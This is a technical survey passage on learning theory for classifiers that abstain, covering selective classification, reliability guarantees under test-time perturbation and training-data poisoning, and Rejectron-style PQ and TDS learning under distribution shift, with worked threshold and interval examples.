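When the hypothesis class is infinite, the rule may abstain on every new input, however many training examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the hypothesis class contains all straight lines in a plane, and the two classes of points lie on facing circular arcs that bulge towards each other. A new point on an arc always lies beyond the chord between its neighbours in the sample, so some line separates it from the training points in its class without misclassifying any of the sample. The learner therefore always abstains, even though lines have a VC dimension of only 3 and are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

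The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how bad this effect is. Let $B(h^*, r)$ contain the classifiers that differ from the true one, $h^*$, on at most a share $r$ of inputs. Then

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr\left[\text{some two classifiers in } B(h^*,r) \text{ disagree on } x\right]}{r}.$$

If every classifier in the version space has error at most $\varepsilon$, the learner abstains on at most a fraction $\theta\varepsilon$ of natural inputs. The last column of the table gives the largest possible disagreement region when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

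| Classifiers | Inputs | $\theta$ | Disagreement region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | evenly spread on a line | 2 | 2% |
| Linear separators through the origin, 9 coordinates | uniform in a ball | at most 9.4 | 7% |
| The same, 3,072 coordinates | uniform in a ball | at most 174 | 92% |
| Lines in the plane | two facing arcs | infinite | 100% |

For $m$ examples from a mixture of normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear separators abstain at a rate of order $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$, for a fixed confidence. This is close to $1/m$ only for enormous samples. With all constants set to 1, the bound drops below 100% at about 5,500 examples in two dimensions and about $10^{281}$ in ten.

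*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) shows that when the abstention region shrinks quickly, active learning, in which the learner chooses which labels to request, needs exponentially fewer labels.

### Thresholds with an attacker

Suppose the largest negative example is 0.40, the smallest positive is 0.55, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.05. An input that arrives at 0.38 lies in the agreement region, but it may have started at 0.43, where the label is uncertain. The original label is certain only if every point within 0.05 of the received input is certain to have the same label. The learner therefore predicts "negative" below 0.35 and "positive" above 0.60, and abstains in between.

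If natural inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive example has an average length of about $2/m$, and the two buffers add twice the attack radius. The natural abstention rate is about 12% with 100 examples and 10.02% with 10,000. More samples shrink only the gap toward zero. The buffers remain because even a learner who knew that the true threshold was 0.50 couldn't safely label an input at 0.47, which an attacker might have moved from 0.49 or 0.51.

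The second term arises because attacks on these data can change the true label. If they could not, a received input would have the same label as its original, so the learner would need no buffers. It could even extend its regions. Since 0.40 is negative, everything the attacker can turn it into, up to 0.45, would also be negative. By the same reasoning, everything from 0.50 upwards would be positive, and only inputs between 0.45 and 0.50 would remain uncertain.

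### A reliability radius for each prediction

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to any hypothesis class and any measure of distance. For each input, the learner outputs a label and a reliability radius $\eta$. The label is correct if the true classifier is in the hypothesis class and the attacker moved the input by less than $\eta$. A radius of 0 means the label is right for the input as received, and a radius of $-1$ means the learner abstains. In the threshold example, an input at 0.30 gets the label "negative" with a radius of 0.10. The designer doesn't have to know in advance how far the attacker can move an input, and the user can decide whether 0.10 is enough.

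This is a stronger guarantee than the certificates from randomised smoothing, which guarantee only that an attack wouldn't have changed the predicted label. A classifier that gives every input the same label meets that condition for every input.

The definition of a correct prediction depends on the application. The paper gives several definitions, and the table shows the regions that the first three require in the threshold example with a radius of 0.05. The last row covers the case in which attacks never change the true label and the learner uses that fact.

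| The learner must give | "Negative" below | "Positive" above |
|---|---|---|
| the original input's label | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| the original input's label, when only negatives have a reason to cheat | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| the received input's own label | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| either label, when attacks never change it | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The second row fits the scoring systems discussed earlier, where no one manipulates an input to get a worse rating. A received input that is certain to be negative must therefore have been negative before any manipulation.

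For each of their definitions, Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee can certify a larger region. They again do this by finding two classifiers that fit the sample but disagree on a possible original input. When predictions are judged against the original input's label, the learner also has to check that all possible original inputs share one label, since a perturbation set could overlap both agreement regions. This can't happen for linear separators and ordinary distances, because a zone of disagreement always lies between the two regions.

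An attacker can still push an input to a place where the learner abstains. The paper therefore also measures the safely reliable region, which contains the natural inputs that keep a radius of at least $\eta_2$ after any attack of length $\eta_1$. With both equal to 0.05, these are the inputs below 0.30 and above 0.65 in the threshold example. For linear separators through the origin in $d$ dimensions, suppose the data have mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is a concave function (normal distributions are one example). With a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, the safely reliable region contains at least

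$$1 - 2(\eta_1+\eta_2) - \tilde O(\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon)$$

of the natural inputs, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and constants that depend on the distribution. The structure is the same as on the line, with a term for the attack that no sample can reduce and a term for the disagreement region that vanishes with more data. The attack term doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. At $\eta_1=\eta_2=0.05$ it is 20% in the theorem, and about 8% for normally distributed data.

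The sample term is harder to reduce. Ignoring logarithms and constants, getting it down to 5% takes about 32,000 examples for nine coordinates and 3.8 billion for 3,072 coordinates. The usual realizable bound on the error of consistent classifiers, which is of order $d/\varepsilon$, would reduce the 3.8 billion to about 3.4 million.

### Corrupted training data

A single false label can remove the true classifier from the version space, and the learner would then certify wrong answers. If the true threshold is 0.48 and someone inserts a negative example at 0.52, the learner will certify an input at 0.50 as negative when it is actually positive. Such data poisoning is a realistic threat to spam filters and recommendation systems, which train on data their users supply.

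*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) allows an attacker to replace any share $\eta$ of the training examples after seeing the test input. The learner considers every classifier with an error of at most $\eta$ on the corrupted sample, not just those with zero error, and predicts only where they all agree. The true classifier disagrees only with corrupted examples, so it is always among them.

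The learner can compute the largest safe $\eta$ for each test input. For each label, it finds the fewest training mistakes made by any classifier in $H$ that gives the input that label, then predicts the label with fewer mistakes. Suppose ten negative examples lie between 0.30 and 0.40. A threshold that labels an input at 0.30 negative can fit the whole sample, but one that labels it positive gets those ten examples wrong. The prediction "negative" is therefore guaranteed to be correct unless an attacker corrupted at least ten examples. Earlier defences, such as training separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and counting their votes, could show only that the attacker hadn't changed the prediction, which could still be wrong.

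The paper also shows that an input stays certified under every attack if and only if all classifiers that differ from $h^*$ on at most a fraction $2\eta$ of the clean sample give it the same label. No learner can do better. If a classifier $h'$ differs from $h^*$ on exactly that fraction, the attacker can relabel half of those examples to match $h'$. Each classifier then disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the sample, and the learner cannot tell which one is true.

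For inputs spread evenly on a line, the learner therefore abstains on a fraction of about $4\eta$ of them, or 4% when 1% of the data is corrupt. For linear separators and data spread uniformly in a ball, the abstention region grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. By the paper's calculation, with nine coordinates and 1% corruption, the learner is confident on more than 80% of inputs, given enough data. With 3,072 coordinates, the same theorem implies that no learner with this guarantee can be confident on more than about 0.05% of inputs, even with unlimited data.

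Finding the fewest mistakes a linear separator can make is computationally hard. For a somewhat weaker attacker, who controls each example with probability $\eta$ and can't choose which ones, Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for log-concave data. It finds a separator with error of order $\eta$, using an existing method that discounts outliers, and then certifies every input that is not unusually far from the origin and is further than order $\eta\sqrt d$ from the boundary, up to a logarithmic factor. Here the unanimous vote reduces to the usual rule of abstaining near the boundary, but with a width that follows from the amount of corruption. The uncertified share of inputs is $\tilde O(\sqrt d\,\eta)$, and a lower bound shows that this is nearly the best possible.

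### Several candidate perturbation types

The robust learners in the last section need to know the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the learner knows only a list of possible sets. For instance, the attacker might change a few coordinates by any amount, or all of them slightly, and the learner may not know the limit in either case.

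If only the attack's limit is unknown, the learner can, in the realizable case, use the largest limit for which some classifier fits the sample robustly. The resulting classifier is also robust to weaker attacks. But two different types of attack can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, all natural inputs are at $-3$ or at 3, with one class at each point. The attacker can move the left-hand inputs by up to $a$ and the right-hand ones by up to $b$, so a threshold is robust only if it lies between $-3+a$ and $3-b$. This interval is very short when $a+b$ is close to 6, and the sample contains no information about $a$ or $b$.

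With abstention, the learner can use a separate threshold for each possibility. A threshold just below 3 protects the left-hand inputs as far as possible, and one just above $-3$ does the same for the right-hand inputs. The learner predicts a label where both thresholds give the same one, and abstains between them. It never abstains on a natural input, and no attack with $a+b<6$ causes a wrong label.

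In general, the learner trains one robust classifier for each of $k$ candidate types and answers only where all $k$ agree. The loss counts wrong labels under attack and abstentions on natural inputs, but not abstentions on altered ones. Suppose each classifier has robust error at most $\varepsilon'$ against its own type.

1. One of the $k$ classifiers is trained for the true type. The learner gives an altered input a wrong label only if this classifier does too, which happens for at most $\varepsilon'$ of inputs.
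2. The learner abstains on a natural input only if the classifiers disagree, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Adding up their errors gives at most $k\varepsilon'$.
3. The inputs in step 1 are already part of the sum in step 2, so the total loss is at most $k\varepsilon'$.

To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, each classifier needs an error of at most $\varepsilon/k$. The theorem by Lechner and colleagues has a factor of $k^2\log(k/\delta)$ in the sample size, but the count above reduces $k^2$ to $k$. Their bound also includes a factor of $2^d$, which comes from the 2019 learner for known perturbation sets. If the candidates are $k$ fully specified sets and each is realizable, the learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri can take its place, and a sample of order

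$$\frac{k\,(d+\log(k/\delta))}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. With $d=10$, $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ and constants set to 1, that is 260 examples for one type, about 1,150 for four and 35,000 for a hundred.

If the disagreement coefficient is finite, the learner doesn't need a list of perturbation types. Lechner and colleagues show that the full version space then protects against every type. Realizability implies that an altered input keeps its true label, and the classifiers in the version space never all agree on a wrong one. But the theorem requires a coefficient that is bounded over all distributions, which rules out lines in the plane because of the facing arcs. A vote among $k$ classifiers still works there. It abstains less because fewer classifiers vote, but its guarantee covers only the listed perturbation types.

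Tolerance, described in the last section, also helps when the learner knows the perturbation set only roughly. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) defines tolerance for general perturbation sets, not only those defined by a distance.

### When no classifier in the class is right

All of these guarantees assume that the true classifier is in $H$. If it isn't, the version space may be empty, or its members may all be wrong on the same input. A large sample will usually reveal the problem in regions that contain data, but an attacker can send inputs from elsewhere. A threshold learner trained on values between 0 and 1 will certify an input at 5 as positive, though no training example is close to it, because every consistent classifier in $H$ labels it positive. The nearest-neighbour rule with a distance limit would abstain.

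One reply is to guarantee only that the learner agrees with the best classifier in $H$ wherever it answers. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) gives a learner that predicts only where all classifiers with nearly the lowest error agree. The region where the learner abstains shrinks at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient. Balcan and others give similar guarantees for attacks at test time (2023) and on training data (2022). These learners can be wrong, but only on inputs where every low-error classifier in $H$ is also wrong. This guarantee seems reasonable for natural inputs but is weaker under attack, because an attacker can search for those inputs.

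The problem is more serious when the perturbation type is unknown. Lechner and colleagues prove that if no classifier in $H$ is perfectly robust, a learner that must always answer can fail even when only the attacker's limit is unknown. Besides samples, such a learner needs a way to test whether the real attacker can defeat a given classifier. All their results with abstention assume realizability.

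### The cost of checking agreement

The learner can check whether all consistent classifiers agree on a test input without listing the version space. It adds the input to the sample, first as a positive example and then as a negative one, and abstains if the data can be fitted in both cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that for linear separators this takes two standard tests of linear separability. With noisy or corrupted labels, the learner has to minimise the number of mistakes instead, which is much harder. Wiener and El-Yaniv got around this with an approximation based on support vector machines. It consistently outperformed abstaining by distance from the boundary, but it lacks the exact method's guarantee.

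Computing the reliability radius presents the same difficulty. For linear separators, the learner can search for the nearest point on which two consistent separators disagree, but this search problem isn't convex, so a solver may miss that point and return a radius that is too large. For neural networks, checking agreement would mean retraining twice for each test input, and failing to find a network that fits doesn't prove that none exists. The 2023 paper leaves an efficient method for networks as an open problem.

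Checking a prediction afterwards can take much less work. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) shows that when an input lies in the agreement region, a small subset of the sample is enough to prove its label. The size of that subset depends on the hypothesis class. For thresholds, a negative training example at 0.40 proves that an input at 0.30 is negative. If up to $b$ examples may be corrupt, $b+1$ negative examples above 0.30 are enough.

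### Hypothesis classes that can fit anything

A large neural network can fit its training data and still give a new input either label. The classifiers in the version space then disagree on almost every new input, so a learner that must never err has to abstain almost everywhere.

A designer who can accept a few errors can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's more flexible rule, which answers in the disagreement region with a fixed probability and so interpolates between the unanimous rule and ordinary learning. A later section covers recent work on data streams that also trades mistakes against abstentions, including *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026).

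*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) keeps the strict guarantee but makes it conditional on the complexity of the true classifier. The user supplies a complexity measure and a limit $b$ on the number of corrupted examples. The learner returns a label and two numbers, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$. Some classifier of complexity $c_{\text{low}}$ gives this label and makes at most $b$ mistakes on the sample. Every classifier that gives a different label and makes at most $b$ mistakes has complexity at least $c_{\text{high}}$. The label is therefore correct if the true classifier has complexity below $c_{\text{high}}$.

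For functions on a line, complexity can be measured as the number of times the label changes from left to right. In one example from the paper, no function with fewer than 7 changes fits the training data. The learner labels a new input positive, with $c_{\text{low}}=7$ and $c_{\text{high}}=9$. If three training examples may be corrupt, $c_{\text{low}}$ falls to 2 and $c_{\text{high}}$ to 4. If seven may be corrupt, the learner labels the input negative, but this label is guaranteed only if the true function never changes label.

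The class of all functions on a line has infinite VC dimension, so without the complexity limit the learner would have to abstain on every new input. With the limit, a sample of order $(b+1)c/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, is enough to certify all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs when the true function has $c$ changes that aren't too close together. For 8 changes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 160 examples without corruption ($b = 0$) and 1,600 with up to nine corrupt ones ($b = 9$). Instead of retraining for each new input, the learner stores the best solutions from the left and from the right and combines them in time proportional to $b$.

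Another measure, the local margin, defines a classifier's complexity at an input as 1 divided by the distance to its decision boundary. With no corruption, the simplest classifier under this measure follows the nearest-neighbour rule, giving an input the label of its nearest training example. If the user assumes that the true boundary is at least $\tau$ away, the learner answers when at least one training example lies within $\tau$ of the input and all such examples have the same label. The distance limit is now an assumption about how close the true boundary comes to the input, whereas in earlier sections it was tuned to balance errors against abstentions.

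A related measure uses the smallest distance between the boundary and any example, including the new one. Blum and Saless compute the optimal answer for two classes with fast matching algorithms, but they prove the problem NP-hard for three or more, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist for those cases. The user also has to choose the complexity limit, and no finite sample can prove that the limit is high enough, although a sample can show that it is too low.

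## Using unlabelled test inputs to decide what to reject

The unanimous learner judges each input separately and abstains wherever two consistent classifiers could disagree, even where no test input lands. A learner that receives its test inputs as an unlabelled batch can use their locations to decide where to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that such a learner can succeed with any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, even if an attacker can replace test inputs with anything.

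Training inputs come from a distribution $P$, and a classifier $f$ in the hypothesis class $H$ gives their true labels. Test inputs come from another distribution $Q$, which may have nothing in common with $P$, and $f$ gives their true labels too. There is no perturbation set. The learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, and has to keep two rates low:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{wrong label}], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{"don't know"}].$$

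This is PQ learning, and the second rate is the natural abstention rate. The learner can't guarantee a low abstention rate on $Q$, because it should abstain on every test input if all of them are of an unfamiliar kind. But its abstention rate on $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of inputs.

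That bound can be loose. Suppose the training photographs show 100 species of mushroom equally often, and the test photographs show ten species equally often, nine of them familiar. The total variation distance is 0.91, yet a learner that abstains only on the new species rejects just 10% of the test photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound that is tighter in this case. Abstentions on inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common in $Q$ as in $P$ make up at most $\Lambda\,\mathrm{rej}_P$ of the test inputs. With $\Lambda = 10$ and a natural abstention rate $\mathrm{rej}_P$ of 0.5%, abstentions on the familiar species make up at most 5% of the test photographs, and the new species adds at most 10%.

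### Why the learner needs abstention and the test inputs

In the first section's example of intervals on a line, every training input could lie between 0 and 50 and be labelled negative, while every test input is at 80. The true interval may or may not contain 80, so a learner that cannot abstain is wrong on the whole test set in one of the two cases.

Being able to abstain isn't enough to guarantee low test error if the learner must choose where to abstain before seeing the test inputs. Let $P$ be uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to a million, and let the true interval contain just one of them, chosen at random. A training sample of 1,000 will almost certainly be all negative. To keep its natural abstention rate below 5%, and its error below 5% when $Q$ is the same as $P$, the learner must answer "negative" on more than 90% of the numbers. The positive number is probably among them,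 and if $Q$ puts every test input there, every answer is wrong. A learner that sees the test batch first finds 1,000 copies of a number that never occurred in training. It can abstain on that number, which accounts for only one in a million natural inputs.

### Rejectron

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for classifiers that are consistent with the training data but disagree with its own classifier on many test inputs.

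1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in $H$ that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs, counting only those that the learner still intends to answer. Call it $c$.
3. If $c$ and $h$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, abstain from now on wherever they differ, and return to step 2.
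4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to label everything that remains.

Suppose the training inputs are 10, 20, …, 90, all negative, and $h$ labels everything negative. The ten test inputs are 4, 17, 33, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 71 and 88, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. An interval that agrees with the training data must fit between two neighbouring training inputs or beyond the outermost ones. The first search finds, say, the interval from 51 to 59, which contains half the batch, so the learner abstains there. No other gap contains more than one test input, so the next search finds a disagreement of only 10% and the algorithm stops. It labels the other five test inputs negative. At most one of these labels is wrong, because the true interval also fits in a single gap. The unanimous learner would abstain on all ten.

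Step 2 takes a single call to a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a given data set. The learner gives the routine $n+1$ copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled with the opposite of $h$'s prediction. Getting one training example wrong then adds more mistakes than getting every test input wrong, so the best classifier fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ on as many of the test inputs as possible. The last section's learner checked agreement in a similar way, but one input at a time.

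### How many samples it takes

The bound on errors within the batch is deterministic. The true classifier $f$ agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it is a candidate in every search. If $h$ mislabelled more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm would continue. The error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ when the algorithm stops, whatever the test inputs are.

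To bound the natural abstention rate, imagine a second set of $n$ natural inputs, from which the attacker made the test batch.

1. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and at most $2/\varepsilon$ classifiers determine the abstention region.
2. The training inputs and the natural test inputs together make $2n$ points. $H$ can label them in at most $(2n)^d$ ways, so at most $(2n)^{2d/\varepsilon}$ different abstention regions are possible on these points.
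3. The region never contains a training input, because all the chosen classifiers agree there. If a region contains $k$ of the $2n$ points, the probability that all $k$ fall in the test half is at most $2^{-k}$.
4. Adding up over all regions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner abstains on at most a share
$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 (2n) + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$
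of the natural inputs.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance the two rates makes each of them at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For intervals, with $\delta = 0.05$, this is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, and 0.9% with a million of each. A designer can trade one rate for the other. With 10,000 of each, limiting errors to 2% raises the bound on natural abstentions to 29%, while limiting errors to 20% lowers it to 2.9%. The bounds for future inputs from $P$ and $Q$ have the same form with larger constants.

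Because of the square root, this bound is worse than the one for ordinary realizable learning, which is of order $d/n$ up to logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the square root. For 10,000 training examples and $d = 2$, their construction makes $P$ uniform over 80,000 numbers and $Q$ uniform over the first 400, of which two are positive. The training sample contains only about an eighth of the 400. The learner can abstain on all 400 and reject 0.5% of natural inputs, or answer "negative" on all of them and mislabel 0.5% of test inputs. Using the few numbers it has seen helps only slightly, and knowing $Q$ exactly doesn't help. Halving these rates takes four times the training data. When an attacker picks the test batch, a second construction shows that the number of test inputs must also be of order $d/\varepsilon^2$.

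### When no classifier is perfect

Suppose instead that the best classifier in $H$ mislabels a share $\eta$ of both the training and the test distribution. Rejectron must then allow some disagreement with the training labels, so it gives each training example a weight of about $1/\sqrt{8\eta}$ instead of $n+1$. With unlimited data, its error is at most $2\sqrt{2\eta} + 2\eta$ and its natural abstention rate is at most $4\sqrt{2\eta}$. At $\eta = 1\%$, these bounds are 30% and 57%, which is a poor guarantee given that the best classifier in $H$ is 99% accurate.

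Part of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose 14 kinds of input each make up 0.5% of $P$, and the training data labels them all "negative", but that label is wrong for one unknown kind. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the 14 kinds, the learner must either abstain on 7% of natural inputs or mislabel 7% of test inputs. In general, no learner can guarantee that the two rates add up to less than $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% here. Random label noise is easier to handle. If each training label is wrong with probability at most some constant less than one half, the learner can use an extra sample of order $dn^2$ to correct the labels before running Rejectron.

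### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and tested them on two batches. Half of each batch was natural. The rest of the first batch was capital letters. For the rest of the second, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed.

They compared SelectiveNet with a simplified version of URejectron. SelectiveNet is a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. URejectron is a variant of Rejectron that chooses its abstention region without using labels. The full URejectron searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs. The simplified version trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstains on inputs that clearly belong to the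 test set.

SelectiveNet's error was 0.8% on the capitals but 77% on the attacker's batch. (That is too high for a batch that is half natural, so it presumably covers only the copied images.) No rule that ignores the test batch can do much better, because the attacker can repeat any misclassified image that the rule accepts. The simplified URejectron had settings with both a low error and a low natural abstention rate on each batch. However, the copied images were easy to tell apart from the training data, and more varied copies would be a harder test.

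### How hard the computation is

Rejectron's search has to fit arbitrarily labelled data, which is NP-hard even for some very simple hypothesis classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace it with reliable learning, in which the learner must make almost no false positives but only has to find as many true positives as the best classifier in $H$ that makes none. (Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the labelling rule stays the same.)

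The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs by its prediction. In the "negative" part, it combines training inputs, which keep their true labels, with test inputs, which are all labelled "positive". A reliable learner then looks for a region that contains many test inputs but almost no negative training inputs. The algorithm abstains on that region and repeats the search until the learner finds no sizeable region. Such a region exists as long as many truly positive test inputs remain in this part, because the region where $f$ is positive contains them and no negative training inputs. The algorithm treats the "positive" part the same way, with the labels reversed.

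Splitting the inputs first is necessary. Suppose $H$ contains the lines through the origin of a plane, the training inputs are $u$ and $-u$, and the test set adds $v$ and $-v$. Every such line gives $v$ and $-v$ opposite labels, so none can separate both of them from both training inputs. After the split, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

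Kalai and Kanade also show that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner, so the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Their difficulty seems to lie between that of ordinary and agnostic learning. Parity functions, which check whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, have an efficient PQ learner, although nobody knew an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels. This PQ learner abstains on any input that isn't a sum of training inputs, with bits added modulo 2. Conjunctions, such as "bits 3 and 7 are both 1", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the problem of learning DNF formulas (ORs of conjunctions), which Leslie Valiant posed in 1984.

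### Abstaining at a fixed price

PQ learning limits abstentions on natural inputs, but a designer may care more about the loss from abstaining on the inputs that actually arrive. In a second paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021; "OOD" means "out of distribution"), Kalai and Kanade return to Chow's loss of 1 for an error and $c$ for an abstention. Their learner fits a classifier $h$, then chooses abstentions to minimise the worst-case loss on the batch over every $f$ that fits the training data. This calculation requires only the batch and the version space.

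In the interval example, with $c = 0.2$, never abstaining has a worst-case loss of 0.5, because the true interval could contain all five inputs in the cluster. Abstaining on every input gives a loss of 0.2. Rejectron abstains on the whole cluster, which also has a worst-case loss of 0.2, because one other label could be wrong. The best choice is to abstain on four of the five. No gap then contains more than one answered input, so the worst-case loss is $(4\times 0.2 + 1)/10 = 0.18$.

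If an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ of the natural test inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$c\gamma + \frac{2d\log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A learner that knew which inputs the attacker had replaced could abstain on only those. Its loss would be $c\gamma$ plus an ordinary error of order $d/n$ on the rest. The actual learner doesn't know which inputs were replaced, but its choice has the lowest worst-case loss, so the same bound applies. For intervals with 10,000 examples, $c = 0.2$ and 5% of inputs replaced, the bound is 1.6%. When test inputs come from a distribution $Q$ instead, the total variation distance between $Q$ and the training distribution replaces $\gamma$, and the bound holds only on average because the number of unfamiliar inputs varies from batch to batch.

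The square-root loss disappears because the learner is no longer penalised for abstaining on natural inputs that aren't in the batch, so it doesn't have to work out which test inputs could have come from $P$. Kalai and Kanade compute the abstentions in polynomial time, given a routine that minimises training mistakes. They use the same method of reversing test labels to find the most damaging consistent classifier. Their polynomial-time algorithm for linear regression doesn't need such a routine.

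### Refusing the whole test set

A weaker guarantee lets the learner check the batch as a whole. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a statistical test, inspired mainly by Rejectron, of whether a change in the data is harmful. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines TDS learning, in which the learner either refuses the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier for all of it. The classifier's error on $Q$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ whenever the learner accepts, and the learner must accept with high probability if $Q$ equals $P$.

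Thresholds illustrate one of their two methods. If the training data show that the true threshold is between 42 and 58, the learner counts the test inputs in that range. If there are too many, it rejects the whole batch. Otherwise, any threshold in the range is accurate enough. The same method works for linear separators through the origin when the training inputs are normally distributed. It fails for separators far from the origin, which give nearly all inputs the same label, because the learner would need exponentially many samples to locate the boundary.

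The other method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ coordinates. If the batch's moments differ from those of $P$, the learner refuses. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are therefore close on the test distribution. The method works for classifiers that lie between two polynomials whose average difference is small. Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods to cover all linear separators. The table gives running times for inputs with $p$ coordinates.

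| Hypothesis class | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separators through the origin | log-concave | polynomial in $p/\varepsilon$ |
| All linear separators | normal | $p^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | uniform bits | $p^{O(\log (s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Regions bounded by $k$ separators through the origin | normal | $2^{(k/\varepsilon)^{O(1)}}$ times a polynomial in $p$ |

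The last row comes from *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024). Earlier methods had base $p$ instead of 2. For some classes, TDS learning can be much slower than ordinary learning. For monotone functions of $p$ bits, it takes time exponential in $p$, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in about $\sqrt p$.

The definition requires acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, so an attacker who alters a few inputs may get the whole batch refused. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives learners that still accept after a moderate shift. It also gives efficient PQ learners, which abstain on individual inputs instead of the whole batch, for several function classes when the training inputs are normally distributed.

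#### From refusing a batch to abstaining on single inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about $P$, the two kinds of learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Suppose a TDS learner accepts a batch of $m$ natural inputs but often refuses $m$ test inputs. Replace the natural inputs with test inputs one at a time. At some step, the probability of acceptance must fall by at least order $1/m$, so the learner's response to that single input is weak evidence of which distribution it came from. Boosting combines many such pieces of evidence to divide the input space into regions, and the new learner treats each according to its contents:

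- Where the TDS learner accepts, it uses that learner's classifier.
- Where nearly all inputs come from $Q$, it abstains, which affects few natural inputs.
- Where nearly all inputs come from $P$, it can give any label, because few test inputs land there.

The obstacles that Kalai and Kanade found for PQ learning therefore also apply to TDS learning without assumptions about $P$. Even for linear separators with a margin, an efficient TDS learner without such assumptions would solve the DNF problem, which was still open in May 2026. The assumptions about $P$ in the table thus seem hard to avoid.

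A learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set, avoids these obstacles. On a line, a binary search with ten requests shrinks the uncertain stretch from 16 to about 0.016. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient method for linear separators in any number of dimensions, with no assumptions about $P$ or $Q$. They contrast this with a 2025 result that such requests don't help in testable agnostic learning, a related problem in which the distribution doesn't shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions and must decide when its surroundings have become too unfamiliar to continue.

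### Who supplies the batch

A moderator reviewing a day's uploads or a laboratory processing samples overnight can collect a batch of inputs before any answer is due, but a self-driving car can't. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a late answer can still be useful. For example, a platform that must label images immediately can run the algorithm daily and remove images it missed earlier, and a cluster of unusual lung scans could reveal a new disease weeks after the first patients. Unlabelled batches also suit private messages, which an operator may not be allowed to show to human labellers.

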